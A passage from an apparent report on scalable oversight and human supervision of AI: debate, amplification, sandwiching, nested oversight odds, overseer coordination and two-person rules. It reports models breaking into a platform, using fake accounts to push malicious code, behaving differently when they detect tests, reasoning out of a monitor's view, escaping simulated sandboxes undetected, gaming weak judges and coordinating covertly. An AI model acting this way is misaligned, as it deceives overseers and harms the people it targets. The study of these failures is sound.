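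Supervisors can ask for long plans to be split into reversible stages with visible results. This limits how much goes wrong before anyone notices, but it doesn't help with effects that appear only after the last stage. Someone also has to review the plan as a whole, and a large group can assign a few members to do only that.

Supervisors can also benefit because there is often a short proof that a system has a flaw, even when there is no short proof that it is safe. Nobody can quickly confirm that a program of 100,000 lines is harmless. But if a second AI system reports that line 4,012 sends users' passwords to an outside address, a programmer can read that line and check the claim. The supervisors then only have to judge specific objections, though they still need a way to ensure that the second system looks hard for flaws and reports the ones it finds.

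## Procedures that let weaker judges supervise a stronger system

Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for procedures that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Most reduce a question that is too hard for the judges to smaller ones they can answer. In theory, this can let a weak judge decide questions far harder than it could answer alone. In experiments with people, the gains have been modest, and usually only one person judged each case, so there is little evidence about what groups could do.

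### Splitting a question among many people

In *factored cognition*, a person divides a hard question into parts that each take a manageable amount of time. Other people answer the parts, dividing them again if necessary, and the first person combines the answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) traces the idea to Ought, a research non-profit. In one of Ought's early experiments, programmers took ten-minute turns working on a mathematical puzzle, each with only earlier programmers' notes to work from.

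Handing work over like this takes time. If each newcomer spends four minutes reading the notes and two adding to them, ten people who work 100 minutes in total spend only 40 of those minutes on the puzzle. Errors also accumulate. If a question has 100 parts, people answer each part correctly 99 percent of the time, and one wrong part spoils the result, the final answer will be right only 37 percent of the time. Getting three independent answers to every part and taking a majority vote raises this to 97 percent but triples the labour.

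Extra labour doesn't help if dividing the question leaves something out, as in the case of the auditor and the harbour. Someone has to know which parts matter, and for the work of a far stronger system this may be as hard as judging the whole.

A large enough question would also use up all the people. If every question splits into ten parts, four rounds of splitting produce 10,000 questions at the bottom. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *amplification*, which replaces most of the people with copies of an AI system:

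1. A person answers hard questions slowly, handing the parts to several copies of a weak AI system.
2. Developers train a new system to give the same answers quickly and without the person.
3. The person answers harder questions with copies of the new system, and developers train the next system on those answers.

Each new system is trained to imitate a person helped by copies of the previous system, which was trained the same way. After many rounds, the system should answer as a huge hierarchy of people would. This works only if training copies the person's judgment faithfully. A bias in an early system will be in every helper of the next one, so adding helpers won't cancel it.

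Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried to automate the splitting. They had an AI model break long answers into single facts, checked each fact with web searches, and asked the model for a verdict based on the results. This was no more accurate than asking a model the original question. One possible reason is that an answer can be wrong even if every fact in it is true, as when a lawyer correctly quotes a rule that doesn't apply to the case.

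### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting AI systems choose which part of a question the judge looks at:

1. Two copies of a system see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
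4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises the point most likely to decide the matter and leaves out others, such as beaches or prices, so the judge reads only one line of argument.

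Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For some exact questions, they showed that a capable opponent can always refute a lie. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose a debater claims there are seven:

1. She has to say how many are in each half. The true numbers are four and two, so to reach seven she claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
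2. Her opponent disputes the second half. She claims one prime from 9 to 12, which is true, and two from 13 to 16, which is false.
3. Her opponent disputes 13 to 16. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and another in 15 and 16.
4. Her opponent disputes the last pair, and she has to claim that 15 is prime.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and she loses.

If the claimed total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so following a false half at each step eventually exposes the liar. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ this way would take 100 halvings, but the judge would only have to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end.

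A judge with only polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, by watching an ideal debate with polynomially many statements. If the same judge checked single answers without a debate, it could decide only questions in NP. Interactive proofs also cover PSPACE and, unlike debate, don't need an opponent as capable as the liar.

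Later theory further reduced the judge's work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to look at very few places in the transcript of an ideal debate. The number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places. The honest debater's work was a bigger problem, because in the 2018 result the debater might need an astronomical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that the honest side can win with limited computation.

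Debate can fail in practice even when it would work under ideal conditions. An opponent who had read in a table that there are six primes up to 16, but couldn't count the primes in either half, would know that the claim of seven was false but not where to attack it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making an argument too long for anyone to find the flaw. The two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. The judge in the example knows for certain whether 15 is prime, but a judge of an ordinary question can get even the last small step wrong.

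### Debates with human judges

According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the first tests with people, in 2022, used one or two turns of debate about long reading passages and didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when GPT-4 debated. By 2024, another team had good results with AI debaters that could read a text the judge couldn't see.

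Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions judge claims accurately. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In 448 sessions, a participant judged a factual claim about the disease after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. In another 448, a participant judged a claim after talking to a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while the adviser lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

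In 140 sessions, the lone adviser argued against a judge who had started with the right answer, and in about half of them the judge gave that answer up. But an adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time is easy to improve on. A fairer comparison for debate would be an adviser that gives its own best answer, which for a good system is usually right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest human study and had 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A lone adviser made no significant difference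 (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

Debate corrected many mistaken people but didn't make them reliable judges. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small for a final accuracy of 57.6 percent to be clearly better than chance. Judges did have some idea of when they were right. In a larger pool that included members of discussion groups, the most confident 28 percent of judgments were correct 75 percent of the time. Supervisors could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to other judges, but an error rate of one in four would still be far too high for most important decisions.

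### Does a panel do better than one judge?

Carro and colleagues also tried panels. Some participants met in groups of two to four to discuss the debate they had read, and a neutral coordinator kept the discussion moving. The researchers later used verdicts that people had given separately to calculate how small panels would have voted.

| Who decided | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
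|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Each member of a discussion group | 52.0% | 63.0%, then 62.2% after discussion |
| Panel, by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Panel, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The weighted vote was almost eight points more accurate than a single judge, largely because the panels combined the single judges' verdicts with those of discussion group members, who had done better after the debate. Individually, these people were right about 61 percent of the time on average. Compared with that, the majority vote gained about one point and the weighted vote about four. Three fully independent judges of that accuracy would have reached 67 percent. The percentages suggest there were only 72 panels, too few to distinguish gains of this size from luck.

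Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, unlike in the card-selection task, where exchanging reasons helped groups a great deal. Perhaps the debaters had already made the useful arguments, so the judges had little new to tell one another. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be due to chance.

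Panels of AI judges did no better. Increasing panel size from three to seven made no significant difference under any rule. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy dropped from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Outvoted members tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in panels of copies, those who had been right switched more often than those who had been wrong. Discussion helped only seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

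Copies of a model make poor panels because they tend to make the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of jurors from the same model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for a stronger one. By the formula for the effective number of judges, a jury of any size with these correlations is worth fewer than two independent judges. Juries that mixed models from different families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

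### Persuading the judge without being right

A debater trained to win will use whatever sways the judge, true or not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tricks in debates about detective stories. One side argued that the real culprit was guilty, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on a first impression.

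The 369 participants judged one debate each. About five people read each altered debate, and the researchers counted each verdict separately. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so randomly chosen tricks would probably have less effect. But a debater trained against people for months might find much more effective tricks.

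A shift of this size would hurt a large panel more than a single judge. If a liar's style lowers each judge's accuracy from 60 percent to 51.4 percent, a single judge loses 8.6 points, but the accuracy of a majority vote among 101 independent judges falls from 98 percent to about 61 percent. Honest debaters could use the same styles, which might cancel the effect, but only if the styles help true arguments as much as false ones.

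In a study of debate as a training method, Kenton and colleagues trained an AI model to solve mathematical problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as a fixed judge, accepted its solution. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its real accuracy fell after an early peak. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent for a solver trained on the true answers.

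However, the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Its false objections beat correct solutions, which is the opposite of what the central claim requires. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. All the judges in this experiment were AI models. People get tired of reading, so a limit might suit them too, but nobody knows whether it would be enough.

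A critic must also know something that the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without further training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Scoring non-experts against experts

Testing any of these procedures requires questions that the judges can't answer and the researchers can. In *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a subject where an AI system knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Ordinary people try to get correct answers out of the system without help from the experts, who then score the results. If non-experts can match the experts this way, the same procedure might one day let experts supervise a system that knows more than they do. This assumes that the gap between experts and that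 system resembles the gap between ordinary people and the system in the test. The AI in such a test usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, either.

In an early test in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the data and found that part of the gain may have come from many people simply answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Someone who knows 20 percent of the answers and copies a model that is right 75 percent of the time on the others will score 80 percent without checking anything. This advantage over the model disappears as models learn more.

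Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with a model that was right on three of them. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the model's 75 percent. Some of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

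The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an AI's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online, for at least $840 in total. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which the AI had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 75 percent for the AI. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the AI was not very good at dividing its answers into parts worth checking.

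The participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The participants knew that the AI was usually right. When they found a web page that confirmed one of its claims, they could take this as support for its conclusion, even if the mistake was elsewhere in the answer. Participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer showed the same bias.

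Each participant worked alone, but their scores suggest that a majority vote wouldn't have helped much. If every question had been equally hard for everyone, luck would have given individual scores a standard deviation of about six points. Among people who saw the AI's answer but not the list, the standard deviation was only four. Scores bunch together like this when most people get the same questions right and the same ones wrong, so a vote would have repeated most of the AI's mistakes.

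Ten other people answered the same questions with no AI help. They averaged 73 percent too, but their scores varied by twelve points, and two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two people out of ten would rarely score that high by luck on 48 questions. Ten people are too few to say whether the AI's answers held back the best researchers in the larger group. But it seems sensible to have at least some members of a panel reach their own conclusions before they see the system's answers.

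Hiding the system's answer may not be enough. Staff who are asked whether their company's new system is safe can guess what it would say, and may hope that it's true. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a special procedure had beaten judges who just read a modern AI system's best answer. Carro and colleagues didn't make that comparison either, since the debaters and advisers in their study argued for assigned sides.

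### Oversight as a rated game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how much weaker than a system its supervisors can be. It treats oversight as a game between a guard, who tries to prevent misconduct, and an opponent, who tries to get away with it. AI models of different strengths played both roles against one another in four games, and the results gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as guard and one as opponent. These ratings are specific to the task, so a model can rate high at hiding harmful code and low at spotting it.

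They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, taken from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They assumed that a model below some minimum ability can't play a game at all, and that above this minimum its rating rises in a straight line with ability until it levels off, as in noughts and crosses. In a good oversight procedure, guards start with an advantage and gain more from extra ability than their opponents do.

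In *nested oversight*, a trusted system supervises one that is slightly stronger. If all goes well, people come to trust the second system too, and it supervises a third. Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to predict how often such a chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | The guard's task | Predicted success |
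|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a hidden opponent within a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice that a program hides harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is the least impressive of the four because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a guard who plays at random almost never wins the other games.

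An illustration shows why a chain can help, and why it can't help much. Suppose that supervisors have a built-in advantage of *a* points, for example because they can inspect the system's work at leisure. If they divide a gap of *g* points into *n* equal steps and every step must succeed, the chance of success is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

If the gap is 400 points and supervisors have an advantage of 300, those who take the whole gap in one step are effectively 100 points behind and succeed 36 percent of the time. If they split the gap into two steps of 200 points, they are 100 points ahead at each step and succeed at each one 64 percent of the time. Both steps succeed 41 percent of the time.

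| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 300 points | Advantage of 600 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 83% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% | 82% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 80% |

Adding steps to a chain of supervision makes each comparison easier, but each step is another chance to fail. If the procedure gives supervisors no built-in advantage, the best chain has only one step, and that step usually fails. Supervisors therefore gain much more from a procedure that favours them than from a longer chain.

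People would do only the first step of such a chain. In the two-step chain with an advantage of 300, if good organisation added 200 points to the human side, the human step would succeed 85 percent of the time instead of 64, and the whole chain would succeed 54 percent of the time instead of 41. Even a perfect group of humans could raise the chain's success rate only to 64 percent, because the AI supervising the second step would be no better.

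Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If each repetition carried a 1 percent chance of irreversible failure, their chance of still being in control would fall to half after about 69 generations. At 10 percent, it would fall to half after about seven.

The predictions for the four games are rough. All the guards were AI models from 2025 or earlier, the opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the researchers didn't test a complete chain. Many of the hidden flaws in the code would have been obvious to a human programmer. In Debate, guards improved with general ability while debaters didn't, which looks promising, but Recchia and colleagues object that the questions never got harder, so the better guards may simply have known more of the answers. A far stronger system would be most useful on questions its supervisors can't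 answer.

### Making the human side more capable

Companies already train their AI systems on judgments from many people, but each person typically rates answers alone. Hiring more raters lets a company judge more answers without making the raters better at judging hard ones. Some proposals would coordinate raters so that the same people could judge harder answers.

The online game Foldit is one model for this. Its players worked on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins as puzzles and together solved some problems that had defeated specialists. When the AI system AlphaFold became better at predicting the shapes of existing proteins, Foldit's developers added it to the game as a tool, and players went on to design new proteins. A supervision game could turn parts of a safety review into puzzles for thousands of people. But in Foldit a computer scores each shape, so players can see at once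 whether a change is an improvement and build on one another's solutions. Nobody has a comparable score for the safety of an AI system's plan.

In another proposal, people rebuild the AI's plan instead of approving it. A computer makes many altered copies of the plan and gives each judge a different one. The judges improve their copies and share what they learn, and the company carries out the plan only if they all arrive at the same version. A harmful detail that serves no purpose for people should disappear, since no judge would have a reason to put it back.

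It would be hard to make enough alterations to remove the harmful detail without making so many that the judges couldn't reconstruct even a good plan. The judges might also put back a harmful step because it looked like a good idea to all of them. The process would be slow and expensive, and it would limit the AI system to plans that people could work out from a damaged copy.

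## Whether people can stay coordinated and act in time

The methods described so far help a group reach the right judgement about an AI system. The group must also notice when a judgement is needed, agree on what to do, and act before the damage is done. This is harder when its members want different things, or when the system behaves differently because it detects that they are watching.

### How long a group takes to act

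On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update caused Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, to send millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Before trading opened, one of the company's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Staff spent about 45 minutes looking for the cause while the orders continued, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. The company lost about $460 million.

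Everyone at Knight wanted the orders to stop, and the orders were not hidden. The company lost the money because nobody recognised the warning or had prepared a way to shut the software down quickly.

Responding takes longer when the people who see the damage aren't the people who can stop it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and were active in its systems for about four and a half days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the intruders were its own agents. (Either company may have known earlier than it said so.)

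Governments usually need months or years to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI is moving at a "lightning pace" while policy is "moving very slowly" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*).

A group that decides faster is more likely to miss problems that take time to appear. Before Anthropic let its staff use the model Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it held a new 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended, a time limit that a larger review panel would also have faced. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, when staff were already using the model under monitoring.

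A group can be more likely than one person to act in time if it doesn't need every member to agree. Suppose five people can order a shutdown, and each has a 90 percent chance of answering an emergency call within ten minutes. If all five have to agree, the chance of reaching everyone in time is only 59 percent. If any three are enough, the chance of reaching at least three is over 99 percent, compared with 90 percent for one person. This assumes that people miss calls for unrelated reasons. They would all miss the call if the phone network failed, or if an AI system that controlled the network blocked it.

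### Overseers with rival interests

The people who know most about a new AI system usually work for the company that hopes to profit from it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety.

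OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many of their colleagues agree with them. But Anthropic's point about internal models is important, because overseers who can only block a public release have no say over how a company uses a model internally. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding and other work.

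Competition between companies makes restraint harder. Suppose that six companies could each release a dangerous kind of system, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that at least one releases it is about 47 percent, even though each company is likely to hold back. Nick Bostrom and colleagues use the term *unilateralist's curse* for this problem, in which any member of a group can act alone and the least cautious member therefore decides for everyone.

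In a dispute with the US Defense Department earlier in 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department stopped using them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so the two companies might have been able to agree on common terms if they had negotiated together.

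Sometimes one company slows down alone. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. The companies were judging different models, so both could have been right. But OpenAI's delay was short. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

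A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Every company can hold this fear sincerely, since each can believe that it is the responsible one.

The companies could agree that none will release a system until all consider it safe. That would give the decision to the most cautious company instead of the least cautious, but it would also let any company block a rival's good product. An independent referee would avoid this, but the companies would first have to agree on the referee and share their secrets with it.

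### Pressure on individual members

A group that relies on one person's approval is only as hard to influence as that person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of AI models when some of them acted against real people outside the test. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

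People have already used this method successfully. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code to XZ Utils, a free program that many computers depend on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. He did, and in 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than he expected.

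The fake accounts made one person's demand look like the opinion of a community. A group that decides by counting opinions therefore has to know that each one comes from a different person. A company's safety committee can easily check its members' identities, but such checks would drive many contributors away from projects like XZ Utils, where strangers work together under invented names.

An AI system might also try to persuade real members. In experiments, AI models have persuaded people more often than ordinary human persuaders did. How many members the system needs to persuade depends on the decision rule. Suppose six members of a nine-person panel oppose a plan and three support it. If the plan needs five votes to pass, the system has to win over two opponents. If the plan goes ahead unless seven people vote to stop it, the system doesn't have to win over anyone.

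A divided panel often does nothing, so it matters what happens when it doesn't act. If an AI system must stop whenever the panel fails to renew its permission, it will only get itself switched off by setting the members against one another. But any ordinary quarrel on the panel will also interrupt useful work.

### When the stronger side is a group too

AI agents can form a group even when nobody intends them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by the AI evaluator METR of the break-in at Hugging Face, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

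Supervisors therefore can't assume that separate AI agents will act separately. This matters most when supervisors use some agents to monitor others, because a monitor helps only if it is willing to warn them. AI agents also have some advantages over people in coordinating. Copies of one model may well interpret an incomplete message the same way, and they can work on a plan for days without sleeping.

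Coordination can also expose AI systems that work together. If a plan requires 1,000 messages and people have a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each one, they have a 63 percent chance of noticing at least one. People who find a message can learn about the whole plan, whereas a single agent leaves less to find because it never has to explain its plan to others. But the calculation assumes that people are looking in the right place. If nobody knows that a channel exists, sending more messages through it may not make discovery more likely.

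### Systems that recognise tests

Supervisors often test an AI system before deciding whether to trust it. If the system can tell it is being tested, its good behaviour may not continue in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

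If a system can recognise tests, supervisors could learn much less from them. Suppose a system misbehaves in one real task out of ten, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognised none of 100 tests, supervisors would almost certainly catch it misbehaving. If it recognised 96 of them, the chance that it would misbehave in at least one of the other four is 34 percent. Hiring more people to read the results wouldn't help, because they would all see the same good behaviour.

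A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looks at Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, where a tool that reads the model's internal activity connected awareness of the test to one of the model's choices in 43 percent of the transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

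Two other attempts to measure the effect had conflicting results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls tentative, that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated 34 percent of the time. When the instructions included a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated only 7 percent of the time. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it.

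Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Correctly telling it what the test measured improved its behaviour, while a wrong explanation made it worse.

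These findings may be compatible. The sentence in peralice's experiment revealed that the test was about behaviour, so it may have explained what the test measured. OpenAI's result is encouraging because it suggests that tests can make models look worse than they are, but it is less reassuring about a system that correctly infers what a test is for and tries to pass.

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence against a model even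 if the model appears to think nothing is real.

Experts who have studied the same incident can disagree about what it means. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason could be better training, or the newer models may recognise tests more often. A supervisor would release a newer model in the first case and perhaps hold it back in the second.

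An alternative to testing a system beforehand is to monitor it while it works. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

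凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, so models can now do more thinking that a monitor can't read.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a program can do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.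 AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### Two people instead of one

Some laws and organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action. The EU's AI Act has a rule like this for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, and these are some of the software's main uses. The EU has postponed the rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

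A trial by London's Metropolitan Police suggests why a second opinion might help. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) studied six deployments in which facial-recognition software reported 42 matches. Human operators rejected 16 and accepted 26. Officers managed to stop 22 of the 26 people, and identity checks showed that 14 of them had been misidentified.

If each of two people wrongly confirms a false match 20 percent of the time, and they err independently, both will confirm it only 4 percent of the time. Requiring both to confirm also loses some correct matches, because if each person recognises 90 percent of them, both will recognise only 81 percent. The requirement is useful when acting wrongly is much worse than not acting, as with an arrest, but it is a poor choice when people have to act quickly to prevent harm.

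The two people may not err independently, especially if both have seen a machine's answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, and even they would often have done better without the suggestion.

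Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether pairs catch an automated aid's errors better than individuals do. In a simulated flight, the aid sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to overlook the problems it missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about the danger of relying too much on the aid made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed.

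People also tend to turn two separate checks into one. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at a children's hospital give 3,563 doses of medicine that officially required a double-check. The second nurse checked independently for only 36 of them. For over 92 percent, one nurse first told the other something that could influence the check. These double-checks took more than six minutes on average and were not associated with significantly fewer errors. Nurses double-checked nearly every dose in some way, which left few other doses for comparison, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

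Two-person rules are better suited to stopping one person from acting alone than to catching subtle mistakes. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, so neither can launch a missile alone. Inspections can fail even in nuclear work. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them across the country. Several crews should have checked the missiles, but nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

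An AI company could require two employees to authorise any change to a system's safeguards, which would protect against one employee whom the system had persuaded or bribed. It could also require two employees to approve the system's work, but this would help much less if both began by reading the system's explanation of it.

### Outside auditors

Auditors from outside a company don't depend on its managers for promotion. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord on AI safety with the White House, but it set no deadlines. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

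| What each company agreed to | By the end of |
|---|---|
| an in-house team that checks whether its models are safe | December 2026 |
| a contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| a public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| a compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

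The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, says the controls are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The pledges are voluntary, and there is no record yet of how well they work. Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

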